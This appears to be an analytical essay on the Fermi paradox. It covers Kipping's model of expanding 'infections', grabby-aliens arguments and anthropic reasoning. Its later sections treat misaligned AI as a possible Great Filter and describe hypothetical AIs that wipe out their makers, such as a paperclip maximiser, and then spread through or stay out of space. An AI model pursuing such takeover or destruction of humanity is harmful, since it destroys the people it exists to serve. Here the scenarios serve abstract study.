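In June 2026, the astronomer David Kipping published a deliberately simple model of how rare expansions would have to be to leave half the universe untouched. His paper, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends an argument by Hart and Tipler, who reasoned that since no self-copying probes are here, nobody else in the Milky Way has ever launched any. Kipping writes about "infections" rather than AI. An infection is any spreading change, whatever its cause, that leaves a galaxy without observers like us.

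The model has three parameters: how often a galaxy starts an expansion, how fast expansions spread, and the earliest time at which one can begin. Kipping makes these assumptions:

- Galaxies are spread evenly through space, with one to every cube about 15 million light years on a side.
- After the earliest start time, every galaxy has the same constant chance per year of starting an expansion.
- An expansion takes over its home galaxy at once, since crossing a galaxy takes so little time compared with the age of the universe.
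- It then spreads as a sphere at a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it, and it never stops or gives up a galaxy.

The filled fraction then follows from the formula above, except that *m* also includes the expected number of expansions that start in the galaxy itself. This adds at most about four millionths to *m* in the cases below. Kipping describes the model as a minimal version of Olson's, without its delays, competing strategies and use of resources. Kipping's model makes no assumption about whether an expansion would be visible.

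Kipping uses two values for the earliest time expansion could start. The star Kepler-444 is about 11.2 billion years old and has five small planets, probably rocky, which suggests that rocky planets existed by the time the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological civilization, so the cautious value is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping thinks it would be surprising if Kepler-444 had the oldest rocky planets anywhere and evolution had never gone faster than on Earth, and so considers 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang more realistic.

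The table shows how common expansions must have been to fill half of the universe by today. The row for near-light speed with the later start follows from Kipping's formula, and the other figures are Kipping's.

| Expansion speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Galaxies per expansion | Stars per expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million | 10¹⁷ |
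| Near light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion | 10²⁰ |

If one galaxy in a billion, or one star in 100 quintillion, has ever started an expansion near light speed, these expansions have already taken over half of the universe. The observable universe would contain only one or two hundred such starting points.

These numbers are easier to believe given how many galaxies a single expansion can reach. At 0.1c, an expansion that began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang has spread about 1.4 billion light years in every direction and reached about 3.4 million galaxies. The average expansion in the model began later and has reached about 650,000. One expansion per million galaxies is therefore enough to fill about half of space. Near light speed, the average expansion has reached a thousand times as many galaxies.

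Kipping had expected the stretching of space to keep most galaxies out of one another's reach. Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, quotes him as saying that this stretching acts "almost like a friction" and that the result for 0.1c was a surprise. At that speed, many expansions starting in different places fill the universe together, though no single one takes it over.

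The thresholds are inexact because they depend on which galaxies are counted. Hanson and colleagues' figure of 8,500 galaxies within 100 million light years is about seven times Kipping's density, presumably because they include more small galaxies. By their count, the threshold near light speed would be one galaxy in seven billion, but the number of expansions in a given volume would be the same. Kipping suggests that stars are a better unit because counting them doesn't require deciding how small a galaxy can be.

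The timing of expansions makes a similar difference. In Kipping's model, expansions were as likely to begin 9 billion years ago as they are today. In Olson's back-of-the-envelope model, none begins until the universe is 7 billion years old, and the rate at which they begin reaches its full value only at 11 billion years. Later expansions have had less time to grow, so it takes more of them to fill half of space. With Olson's timing and Kipping's density of galaxies, the threshold for expansion near light speed is about one galaxy in 110 million.

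Like Ivliev, Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objects to the idea that expansions are this rare because civilizations decide against them, since a single exception would be enough. Olson's *Capturing the cosmos* extends this objection to time. If people agreed for a thousand years to leave the cosmos alone, and someone then launched one probe, the result would be the same as if they had never agreed.

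An AI might also expand without anyone deciding that it should. Olson doubts this is likely, because telling an AI to stay within a small region of space seems much easier than telling it to make everyone happy. That may be right, but if every galaxy had produced just one civilization with powerful AI, this safeguard could fail only about once in a billion times for half the universe to stay empty.

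A reader of Centauri Dreams raised a different objection, that nobody knows whether a probe can survive such a journey and keep copying itself without fatal errors. Kipping's calculation cannot be used to settle this. If no such probe is possible, no expansions occur, however many civilizations exist.

### Faster expansions must be rarer

Faster expansions are harder to see, but they also fill space sooner. Doubling the speed lets every expansion reach twice as far in the same time and take in eight times the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg found roughly this effect when they calculated that probes launched two billion years ago could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies at 0.5c and from 16.7 million at 0.99c.

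Let *N* again be the number of expansions we would expect to begin in our past light cone. Of these, *v*³*N* would have reached us by now, and (1 − *v*³)*N* would be visible but still on their way.

Suppose we want at least half of the universe to be untouched, and we also want a civilization in the untouched part to have at least an even chance of seeing no expansion. The first condition requires *v*³*N* to be no more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The second requires the same of (1 − *v*³)*N*. In Kipping's model with the earlier start, *N* is 0.69 when one galaxy in a billion has started an expansion. If we would recognise every expansion, the two conditions allow at most one for this many galaxies:

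| Expansion speed | To leave half the universe untouched | To make an empty sky at least as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.5c | 125 million | 875 million |
| 0.79c | 500 million | 500 million |
| 0.9c | 730 million | 270 million |
| 0.99c | 970 million | 30 million |

Slow expansions must be rare because we would otherwise see them, and fast ones must be rare because they would otherwise have taken most of the universe. Adding these two conditions shows that, if both hold, *N* cannot exceed 2 ln 2 at any speed, which is one expansion for every 500 million galaxies.

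Defenders of the selection reply drop the first condition, since they need only some places to be untouched. At an expansion speed of 0.99c, they can allow about thirty times as many expansions as before, or one for every 30 million galaxies. But the untouched part of the universe shrinks from about half to one part in seven billion.

Even this is far from an expansion in every galaxy. If every galaxy produced one, the expansions would have to travel within about one part in three billion of light speed for us to have an even chance of seeing an empty sky. The detours between galaxies that Olson measured would by themselves slow a frontier by about 1%. Speed can therefore hide expansions that are rare among galaxies, but not ones that nearly every galaxy produces. This limit matters for the Great Filter, the puzzle of why so few places produce an expansion at all.

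If we would not recognise an expansion, only the first condition remains, and at 0.1c it allows one expansion for every million galaxies.

### Could we live in a leftover gap?

Kipping considers the objection that if expansions have filled half of the universe, we may live in the other half, and answers that a small change in the parameters would fill nearly all of it. To show this, Kipping repeats the calculation for a universe that is 99.9% full. At 0.1c with the earlier start, filling that much takes one expansion for about every 10¹⁶ stars, compared with one for every 10¹⁷ to fill half.

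At every speed and start time, a universe is half full when *m* is 0.69 and 99.9% full when *m* is 6.9. Because *m* is proportional to how often expansions begin, a tenfold increase in that rate takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full. The rate need only increase by a factor of about 66 to take it from 10% full to 99.9% full, and estimates of the rate could be wrong by many powers of ten. If we knew only that the rate lay somewhere in a range much wider than a factor of 66, we should expect the universe to be either nearly empty or nearly full.

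By Kipping's formula with the earlier start, a universe that is half full today was 10% full about 4.4 billion years ago and will be 90% full about 5.5 billion years from now. The future date hardly depends on whether new expansions keep beginning, because nearly all of the future growth comes from those that already exist. The transition therefore lasts about ten billion years, much longer than Centauri Dreams suggests by comparing the tipping point to a teapot, in which water does not stay for long on the threshold of becoming steam. It would be a coincidence for expansions to begin at a rate that puts the transition in our own era, but a civilization could easily arise during a transition this long.

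The reply works even if the universe is 99.9% full, because a thousandth of the galaxies are still untouched and any observers like us will be found there. Kipping accepts that an infinite universe would always contain some gaps, so our existence is consistent with almost any filled fraction. Whether we should be surprised to find ourselves in so small a remainder depends on how we reason about our place among observers, which Kipping also discusses.

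If AI expands at 0.1c, a civilization in a gap between expansions should see several hundred of them in a half-full universe and thousands in a 99.9% full one. We could live in such a gap without knowing it only if we failed to recognise nearly all of these expansions. If AI expands at 0.99c, a civilization in a gap has an 81% chance of seeing none, even in the 99.9% full universe.

The gap would last a long time by human standards. In a universe 99.9% full today, expansions would take about 340 million years to reach half of the still-untouched galaxies, and in a half-full universe they would take nearly three billion. In the 99.9% full universe, the nearest frontier would typically be about 340 million light years away if it moved near light speed, but only about 34 million light years away if it moved at 0.1c. The infrared survey of 100,000 nearby galaxies reached well beyond 34 million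 light years and found no region full of machines.

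## What does our place in cosmic time say about unseen expansions?

A gap between expansions can last longer than a civilization, but it shrinks as the expansions around it grow. This is the basis of the timing objection, which a commenter raised in 2012 under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. The commenter argued that if fast expansions were common, most civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. A defender of the reply found this worrying and asked whether we are late.

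The objection depends on when we exist and not on what we see in the sky, so it applies equally to expansions that give no warning and to expansions we would not recognise.

### How late would we be?

Olson turns the objection into a formula. Let *F*(*t*) be the relative rate at which human-stage civilizations would arise if nothing interfered, and let *g*(*t*) again be the untouched share of space. The chance that a randomly chosen civilization of this kind appears around time *t* is proportional to the product:

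*p*(*t*) = *F*(*t*)*g*(*t*) / ∫ *F*(*t*′)*g*(*t*′) d*t*′, with the integral taken over all of cosmic history.

*F* rises as more planets become old enough for intelligent life, while *g* falls, slowly at first and then steeply. If expansions begin more often, the product of *F* and *g* peaks earlier, and we are later relative to that peak.

Olson uses this to set an upper limit on how often expansions begin. Expansions take up little new space today if they are very rare, or if they are so common that they took nearly everything long ago. Untouched space disappears fastest today at some rate in between. Olson proposes this as the highest plausible rate, since opportunities for civilizations like ours are then running out quickly. The loss of space today is proportional to *m*e^(−*m*), where *m* is again the expected number of expansions that could have reached a given galaxy by now. This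 is greatest when *m* is 1, at which point 1 − 1/e of the universe, or about 63%, is taken.

At this limit, we are among the last 7.2% of human-stage civilizations in Olson's most detailed model, which follows the formation of Earth-like planets around sunlike stars, and among the last 10.4% in a model where small, long-lived stars keep producing civilizations at a steady rate. Arriving this late is only mildly surprising, and Olson describes the limit as reasonable but not particularly strong.

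Our date would be much more unusual in a fuller universe. By the same formula, with the steady rate, we would be among the last 16% of human-stage civilizations in a half-full universe and the last 2% in one that is 90% full. In a universe that is 99.9% full, only about one in 9,000 would appear as late as we did. The commenter's objection is therefore strong against a nearly full universe but weak against a half-full one.

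These ranks depend on the fraction of the universe that is filled, not on expansion speed, so faster expansion doesn't make our date less surprising. It does make the expansions harder to see. At Olson's limit, the chance of seeing at least one is 99.9% at 0.5c, 31% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c. Near light speed, expansions could have filled 63% of the universe without making either our date or our failure to see any expansions very surprising.

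### Dating a disaster nobody could see

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had used a date in a similar way in 2005. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considered several disasters, including vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a bubble of the lower state might form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The bubble would arrive with its own light, so nobody could see it coming or survive to record it.

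Tegmark and Bostrom thought Earth's survival was a poor guide to how often such disasters happen, so they used its formation date instead. They calculated when observers' planets should have formed if disasters struck on average once every billion years, every two billion, and so on up to ten billion. More frequent disasters would mean that the typical observer's planet formed earlier. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be improbably late if disasters were very frequent. From this they derived upper limits on the risk, including a limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the chance that a particle accelerator destroys Earth.

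*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the reasoning is fundamentally mistaken. If disasters destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting for any given number of years as one that forms early. The typical formation date therefore doesn't depend on how frequent the disasters are, so we can't infer their frequency from when Earth formed.

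That is correct for disasters that destroy a planet but leave room for new planets to form. An expansionist AI keeps the space it takes, as a bubble of vacuum decay would, so a planet that forms late can produce observers only if its neighbourhood has stayed untouched since long before the planet existed. The error pointed out in the reply therefore does not apply to expansions, and the date at which we exist remains evidence about how common they are.

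### Two rules for reasoning about our place

How much our date in cosmic history counts as evidence depends on how we should reason about being one observer among many. Philosophers disagree about this, and the two best-known rules can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the calm universe, nobody expands and 100 human-stage civilizations arise, 10 now and 90 later. In the crowded universe, expansions leave room for only four, two in the past and two now. You know that your civilization arose now, but not which universe you are in.

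Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a chosen class of actual observers, called the reference class. If the class is human-stage civilizations, a random member has a 10% chance of arising now in the calm universe and a 50% chance in the crowded one, so our date favours the crowded universe by five to one.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict. The calm universe has ten civilizations in our situation and the crowded one has two, so SIA favours the calm universe by five to one.

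The 2012 commenter claimed that the objection works whether one looks at the number of observers who see what we see (in effect, SIA) or at their proportion (in effect, SSA). One can test this claim by applying both rules to Olson's models, starting with SSA. The table shows how probable our date is in a partly filled universe relative to one with no expansions. In the middle column, only sunlike stars produce civilizations, the last of which appear when the universe is 26 billion years old. In the last column, small stars continue to produce them for ten trillion years.

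| Share of the universe filled today | Only sunlike stars | Small stars as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 times as probable | 1,000 times |
| 63% | 0.9 times | 900 times |
| 90% | 0.3 times | 300 times |
| 99% | 0.04 times | 40 times |
| 99.9% | 0.005 times | 5 times |

If civilizations arise only around sunlike stars, the commenter is right about nearly full universes. Our date counts against a universe that is 99.9% full by about 200 to one, but it hardly helps us tell a half-full universe from an empty one. If civilizations also arise around small stars, our date becomes evidence for expansions. Without expansions, nearly all civilizations would arise trillions of years from now, and our date would be extraordinarily early. In this case, even a universe that is 99.9% full fits our date better than an empty one.

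### What SIA favours

Under SIA, a hypothesis gets weight in proportion to the number of human-stage civilizations that would exist today if it were true. If, as Kipping assumes, expansions begin in proportion to how often civilizations like ours would otherwise arise, there are few such civilizations today when both are rare, because life is rare, and also when both are common, because expansions have taken the space. Their number is proportional to *m*e^(−*m*), the same expression as in Olson's limit, so it also peaks when 63% of the universe is full. A universe that is 1% full gets about a 37th of the weight at the peak, and one that is 99.9% full gets about a 53rd.

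SIA therefore penalises both a nearly full universe, as the commenter thought, and a nearly empty one. This result depends on the link between civilizations and expansions. If civilizations could be common while almost none of them expanded, SIA would favour that possibility even more.

Kipping also considers a version that counts moments of experience over the whole of cosmic history instead of observers alive today. In a rough model of the expanding universe, if expansions are a hundred times as common, they fill half of space in a tenth of the time. But civilizations also arise a hundred times as often, so about ten times as many moments of experience occur before half of space is filled. This version favours universes that produce many civilizations and then fill up quickly. Kipping warns that the calculation is incomplete because it leaves out the time life needs to evolve and the limited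 lifetimes of stars.

Kipping goes further and argues that SIA lends some support to the existence of expansions. Under SIA, we should expect a universe crowded with civilizations if nothing suppressed observers, which seems to conflict with Fermi silence. Those who accept SIA therefore need some process that prevents observers from arising or removes them. Expansions would do this very effectively and require no new physics, but Kipping accepts that there are other candidates.

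Kipping compares the argument to the physicist Steven Weinberg's successful prediction of the cosmological constant, which sets how fast the expansion of space accelerates. Weinberg reasoned that the constant had to lie in the small range that allows observers to exist. The comparison supports the method more than the conclusion. Our failure to detect other civilizations conflicts with a crowded universe only if we would have noticed its inhabitants, and astronomers have searched very little of the sky for civilizations no more conspicuous than ours.

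### The chance of seeing an expansion under SIA

Olson used SIA to calculate how likely we are to see an expansion when we have no idea how common they are. Let *N* be the expected number of expansions that begin in our past light cone. Olson's prior gives each tenfold range of *N* the same probability, so *N* is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. The prior density is therefore proportional to 1/*N*.

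SIA multiplies this prior by the number of civilizations in our position. That number is proportional to *N*, because more expansions mean more civilizations that could have started them, and to e^(−*v*³*N*), the share of space still untouched. Olson assumes that the fraction of civilizations that go on to expand is independent of how often expansions begin, so this fraction drops out. The *N* cancels the 1/*N* in the prior, and the result, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to one, is

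*p*(*N*) = *v*³e^(−*v*³*N*).

For any particular *N*, an untouched civilization sees no expansion with probability e^(−(1 − *v*³)*N*). Averaging this over all values of *N* gives

*P*(none visible) = ∫ *v*³e^(−*v*³*N*) e^(−(1 − *v*³)*N*) d*N* = *v*³ ∫ e^(−*N*) d*N* = *v*³.

The chance of seeing at least one expansion is therefore 1 − *v*³. It is above 50% at speeds below about 0.8c, but only 3% at 0.99c.

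The same expression gives the share of our past light cone in which a visible expansion can begin. Olson did not assume that the two would match. The share is a ratio of two volumes and does not depend on how rare expansions are, whereas the probability is an average over every possible rate, so it depends on the prior. If equal ranges of *N* had equal weight, so that *N* was as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 9 and 10, the probability would be 1 − *v*⁶, which at 0.9c is 47% instead of 27%.

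To see where the match comes from, suppose *N* rises from zero. After the cancellation, every value of *N* has the same weight, provided that we would still exist. On average, the first expansion anywhere in our light cone appears when *N* reaches 1, and the first one that would have reached us appears when *N* reaches 1/*v*³. We exist until *N* reaches the second value, but our sky is empty only until it reaches the first, so the sky is empty for a fraction *v*³ of the range in which we exist.

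Under Olson's distribution, before we look at the sky, the filled fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%, so its average is 50%. Kipping's peak at 63% therefore identifies the most favoured order of magnitude for the appearance rate, but does not measure how full the universe is. Seeing no expansions lowers the average to 11% if they travel at 0.5c, but only to 49% if they travel at 0.99c. Someone who accepts SIA and Olson's prior, and thinks near-light-speed travel is practical, should expect about half the universe to be full already, even though we see no expansions.

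A perfect search that found no expansions would also hardly change the long-term forecast. For expansions at 0.99c, Olson's formula would still give an expected untouched fraction of the universe of only 0.6% in the far future.

Olson is wary of drawing so much confidence from so little evidence. SIA narrows the appearance rate to a range of about three powers of ten, however wide the prior, and the details of cosmic history barely affect the result. Olson compares this to the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment in which a believer in SIA is so sure that life is plentiful that he keeps betting on it even as experiments count against him, and goes deep into debt. Olson considers SIA the weakest assumption behind the result.

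### The claim that we are early

Hanson and colleagues offer the closest thing to positive evidence for expansions we cannot see. They argue that humanity appeared surprisingly early and that expansions would explain why.

Their argument starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. To produce a civilization, a planet must pass through several hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than the planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. If a step takes an average of *a* years and only *T* years are available, the chance of completing it is about *T*/*a*. The chance of completing *n* such steps in the right order is about

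*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ).

The chance therefore grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization, and one that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely. Researchers use the same mathematics to model cancer, where one cell typically has to acquire six or seven rare mutations within a person's lifetime.

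On the rare planets that complete all *n* hard steps, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. Each step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the time left at the end averages the same, so we can estimate *n* from Earth's history. Earth will have been suitable for life for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion of those years remain, which suggests about four hard steps, but life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. The estimate is therefore rough, and Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value.

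About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, some about two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable for much longer than Earth, the power law makes advanced life far more likely on them, and most civilizations should arise there in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11% or so.

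If expansions fill the universe within the next several billion years, they would set a deadline for new civilizations to arise. The later civilizations that make us look early, on the planets of small stars, would never appear. We would then be comparing ourselves only with civilizations that arose before the deadline, and the time of our arrival would be typical.

To estimate how close the deadline is, Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is a random draw from the dates at which expansions begin. They conclude that expansions now occupy 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants might meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Both estimates depend on that assumption. If expansions set the deadline and our date is typical, the universe must already be partly full.

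### Is the earliness real?

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that life on Earth had passed some hard steps. Kipping now cites Mills and colleagues (2025) for a forceful challenge to it. If complex life had to wait for a slow change in the environment, its late appearance would not show that it was improbable. Hanson and colleagues allow for such delays, which would reduce the number of hard steps they infer from Earth's history.

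However, we could still look early without any hard steps. In the last column of the SSA table, small stars produce civilizations at a steady rate, with no power law, and our date is a thousand times more probable in a half-full universe than in an empty one. The result depends most on whether the planets of small stars can produce civilizations at all.

Planets around small stars may not be able to support civilizations. A small star is dim, so a planet must orbit close to it to stay warm. The same side of the planet may then always face the star, and flares may strike it with radiation. Such planets might also lose their atmospheres or overheat in a runaway greenhouse effect. If these problems rule out civilizations there, most of our supposed competitors will never exist, and we don't need a deadline to explain why we appeared when we did.

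Hanson and colleagues reply that humanity still looked early even when they heavily favoured larger stars as places for life. To avoid that result, one would have to exclude small stars almost entirely, which they think assumes too readily that advanced life can arise only as it did on Earth. Many planets appear to be covered by oceans, for instance, and most of the problems with small stars would matter much less there.

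### A replication with a different answer

Tristan Cook tested the argument in 2022 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook's model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the share of civilizations that expand, and how fast they expand. Cook assigned probabilities to the possible values of each, then updated them using when we appeared in cosmic history, Earth's age and remaining habitable time, and the absence of visible expansions.

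Using SSA with human-stage civilizations as the reference class, Cook failed to reproduce the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues. The middle of Cook's three sets of starting assumptions gave an 85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, and the other two gave 64% and 92%. With SIA, the probability was below 0.1% for all three sets.

The SSA result differs because Cook's model left open whether planets of long-lived stars are habitable. Either a deadline or uninhabitable planets would make our date typical, and the calculation mostly favored uninhabitable planets. Even when Cook started with only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, the update raised that chance to 55%, and the confidence that we are alone was still 58%. Only someone already certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life should conclude from SSA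 that expansions probably lie in our future.

Visibility also affects these estimates. In one test, Cook assumed that the longest-lived planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years and spread the starting probabilities evenly across wide ranges. The confidence that we are alone was 59% after updating on seeing no expansions in the sky, but 40% after updating on the weaker observation that we are not inside one. The lower figure is more relevant for anyone who doubts that we would recognise an expansion.

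Cook also identifies an inconsistency in the original argument: the claim that we are extremely early depends on comparing us with two different groups of civilizations. To estimate the number of hard steps, Hanson and colleagues in effect compare us with civilizations on planets that stay habitable about as long as Earth. To show that we are early, they compare us with all civilizations on all planets. If we use the narrower group for both purposes, Earth's history still suggests several hard steps, but we are not particularly early, because star formation will end and such planets will stop producing civilizations within about 50 billion years. If we use the wider group for both, the fact that we live on a short-lived planet is evidence against several hard steps combined with very long-lived planets, since that combination would put nearly everyone on the long-lived ones.

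This weakens the claim considerably, but it does not show that expansions are absent. Replacing SSA with SIA changes Cook's answer from near certainty that we are alone, under the most pessimistic assumptions, to near certainty that we are not.

### Why are we not inside an expansion?

SSA becomes harder to apply when we ask who belongs in the reference class. In the example with two universes, we counted only human-stage civilizations. Suppose the expansions in the crowded universe also contain a million civilizations' worth of observers. A random observer there has about a two in a million chance of being in our position, compared with one in ten in the calm universe. SSA then favours the calm universe by 50,000 to one, instead of the crowded one by five to one.

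Hanson and colleagues reason that if civilizations around small stars were common, we would probably belong to one, so something must prevent them. Barta (2023) objects in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* that, by the same reasoning, if expansions were common and full of observers, we would probably belong to one of those. Barta adds that expansions would then fail to explain our earliness, because we would be early compared with the observers inside them.

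One answer is to leave members of expansions out of the class because we know we are not among them. Barta replies that we also know we do not live around a small star, so we could leave out observers who do for the same reason. If the class contained only civilizations around yellow stars, our early position would be typical, and we would not need expansions to explain it.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson reports that Hanson admits the theory does not explain why our experience comes from before the expansions, although there may be trillions of times more experiences inside them. Hanson takes it as a brute fact that our experience is human-like and tries to explain from there why we live when we do. This starting point is consistent, but it is a choice of reference class, and the strength of the evidence depends on that choice.

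Cook also tried the wider class, which includes all observers. Under the middle assumptions, and with no simulations of people like us inside expansions, this raised the confidence that we are alone from 85% to 89%. The change is small because the narrower class already favoured our being alone.

SIA avoids this problem because it counts the observers in our situation, and adding others who know they live inside an expansion doesn't change that count. But expansions might also contain observers who believe they are in our situation. Cook considers civilizations that simulate their own past or the histories of others. Using Bostrom's estimate of how many human lives a group of galaxies could simulate, Cook calculates that a civilization using a hundred-million-billionth of its resources for one second would create as many human-like observers as its entire early history had contained. The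 third premise of the selection reply would then be false, since most observers who see an empty sky would be inside an expansion, looking at a simulated sky.

An expansion might also contain no observers. Barta considers automated machines that spread without inhabitants, and expanding aliens that act intelligently but have no conscious experience. Barta doubts that either describes aliens in general, since even a tiny population per galaxy would soon outnumber everyone who lived before the expansion. Lorec, in *Re Hanson’s Grabby Aliens*, similarly objects that expansions cannot explain why we are early if future aliens are numerous and sentient, and contrasts such aliens with AIs that pursue goals without feeling anything.

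A misaligned AI that has no experiences and creates no one who does adds nobody to any reference class of conscious observers. Barta's paradox does not arise for such an AI, though it still arises for a civilization that fills its galaxies with people. Under SSA with all conscious observers in the reference class, finding ourselves outside an expansion is therefore evidence against populated expansions, but not against expansions by such an AI.

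## Could misaligned AI still be the Great Filter?

Hanson's filter concerns only whether something expands, so it makes no difference whether what expands is conscious or whether its makers are still alive. If an AI without experiences replaced every civilization that built one, it would still be natural to say that AI had filtered those civilizations out. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* took this view of intelligent life that evolves into something clever but unconscious, saying this "sure sounds like extinction".

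### Two meanings of "filter"

People who call AI the Great Filter may mean that AI ends most civilizations that build it, or that AI explains why the universe looks empty. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Suppose a thousand civilizations build powerful AI, 999 of them die as a result, and each of the 999 AIs then spreads through space. If the one surviving civilization also expands, the thousand civilizations have produced a thousand expansions, and AI has done nothing to keep the universe empty.

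This is why Grace denied that expanding AI is a filter in Hanson's sense. Such an AI can filter out biological civilizations, but it still expands, which is what the filter is supposed to prevent.

In the discussion under *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, one commenter offered observer selection as an alternative to an early filter. Another answered that if no AI has arrived, none began in our past, and "the question of the great filter remains to be explained". The second commenter was right, because the speed of expansions doesn't explain why so few begin, even if it can hide them from us.

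### Civilizations multiplied by *q*

A civilization at our stage has some chance *q* of giving rise to an expansion, whether by its own descendants, an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Olson and Ord accordingly split the appearance rate into factors:

*f*(*t*) = *γ* × *q* × *F*(*t*).

Here *γ* is the peak rate at which human-stage civilizations arise in untouched space, and *F*(*t*), which has a maximum of 1, describes how the rate changes over cosmic history. The filled fraction and the number of visible expansions depend on *γ* and *q* only through their product.

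That product has to be very small. Kipping estimates that if one galaxy in a billion has ever started an expansion near light speed, these expansions fill half the universe. The expected number that could have reached us is then 0.69. If one galaxy in a million had started an expansion, the expected number would be about 690, a thousand times larger. The chance of an untouched Earth would be about *e*⁻⁶⁹⁰, or one in 10³⁰⁰. To expect one untouched galaxy, we would need a universe 10²⁸⁹ times the size of the part we can observe.

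So if the universe has a reasonable amount of untouched space, either human-stage civilizations are extremely rare or almost none of them lead to an expansion. The table shows the trade-off between these two for expansion near light speed.

| Human-stage civilizations that would have arisen so far | Largest *q* that leaves half the universe untouched |
|---|---|
| One per galaxy | One in a billion |
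| One per thousand galaxies | One in a million |
| One per million galaxies | One in a thousand |
| One per billion galaxies | Any value |

A defender of the selection reply who needs only a few places to remain untouched can allow somewhat more expansions. At 0.99c, as we saw, there is a 50% chance of an empty sky if one expansion occurs for every 30 million galaxies. With one human-stage civilization per galaxy, *q* would still have to be about one in 30 million.

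In the top row, the filter is mostly ahead of civilizations like ours, and it cannot be expansionist AI. If even one civilization in a million produced such an AI, *q* would be at least one in a million, a thousand times higher than this row allows. In the bottom row, nearly all the filtering happens before our stage. Expansionist AI could then kill every civilization that gets this far, but it would explain none of the emptiness.

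Kipping regards the required rate, roughly 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, as a fine-tuning problem like that of the physical constants. The rate looks less strange if we treat it as the product of several small probabilities. Ten obstacles that each stop 99 in 100 would together let through one star in 10²⁰. If we have already passed nine of them, *q* is 1%.

### An AI that kills its makers and stays at home

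Misaligned AI could be the Great Filter in Hanson's sense if it destroyed civilizations and then did not expand into space. A commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* imagined an AI told to make a trillion paperclips, which wipes out humanity in the process and shuts down once it has made them. Another pictured millions of AIs with no goal of surviving or expanding, which stay on their home planets until the planets die.

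With one human-stage civilization per galaxy, misaligned AI could be the Great Filter only if all but about one in a billion of these AIs stayed at home. A participant in the 2012 discussion thought the idea absurd because it replaces the unlikely assumption that every biological civilization declines to colonize the galaxy with "super-convergence among autonomous robotic civilizations not to colonize".

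A misaligned AI may have reasons to leave home other than making sure it succeeds. An AI that destroys life on its planet to end suffering would probably realize that life could arise elsewhere. An AI with no interest in colonizing the universe might still object to someone else doing it. One commenter thought many moralities were compatible with staying at home, but far fewer with leaving the universe to potential rivals.

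AIs that stay at home could still account for a modest part of the filter. If such AIs wiped out 99% of civilizations, that would cover two of the nine powers of ten in the top row of the table.

Other late filters would have to be just as reliable. In 2012, one commenter suggested that humanity might have been lucky to survive the Cold War. Another replied that such luck was not nearly enough, since some aliens would be better at cooperating than we are. Someone else proposed that species usually die just before they can build AI. That would require a deadly technology to arrive shortly before powerful AI almost everywhere, but different civilizations would presumably discover technologies in different orders. It is more plausible that an early filter has very few exceptions, because it does not depend on anyone's choices.

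### How many civilizations per expansion?

Hanson and colleagues approach the trade-off from the other side, asking how many human-stage civilizations there must be for every one that expands (the ratio 1/*q*) for us to have any hope of finding one that hasn't expanded. An informal Twitter poll by one of them gave a ratio of about 2.5 for humanity, or a 40% chance that we expand.

In their model, the search for other civilizations needs a much higher ratio. The middle column of this table gives their figures for three places to look. The last column gives the expected number of civilizations in each place if the Twitter poll were right about civilizations in general.

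| Where to look | Ratio needed to expect one other civilization | Expected number at a ratio of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, if it was active when the light now reaching us set out | Over 1,000 | Under 1 in 400 |
| In the Milky Way, at any time in the past | Over 10,000 | Under 1 in 4,000 |
| In the Milky Way, active now | Over 10 million | Under 1 in 4 million |

These figures depend on three assumptions: the chance of an expansion having begun grows as the sixth power of time, expansions move at light speed, and a civilization that does not expand lasts a million years. If such civilizations last only 100,000 years, the ratios for active ones are ten times higher. If expansions move at half the speed of light, the ratio for the Milky Way's whole past falls by a factor of eight and the other two by a factor of four.

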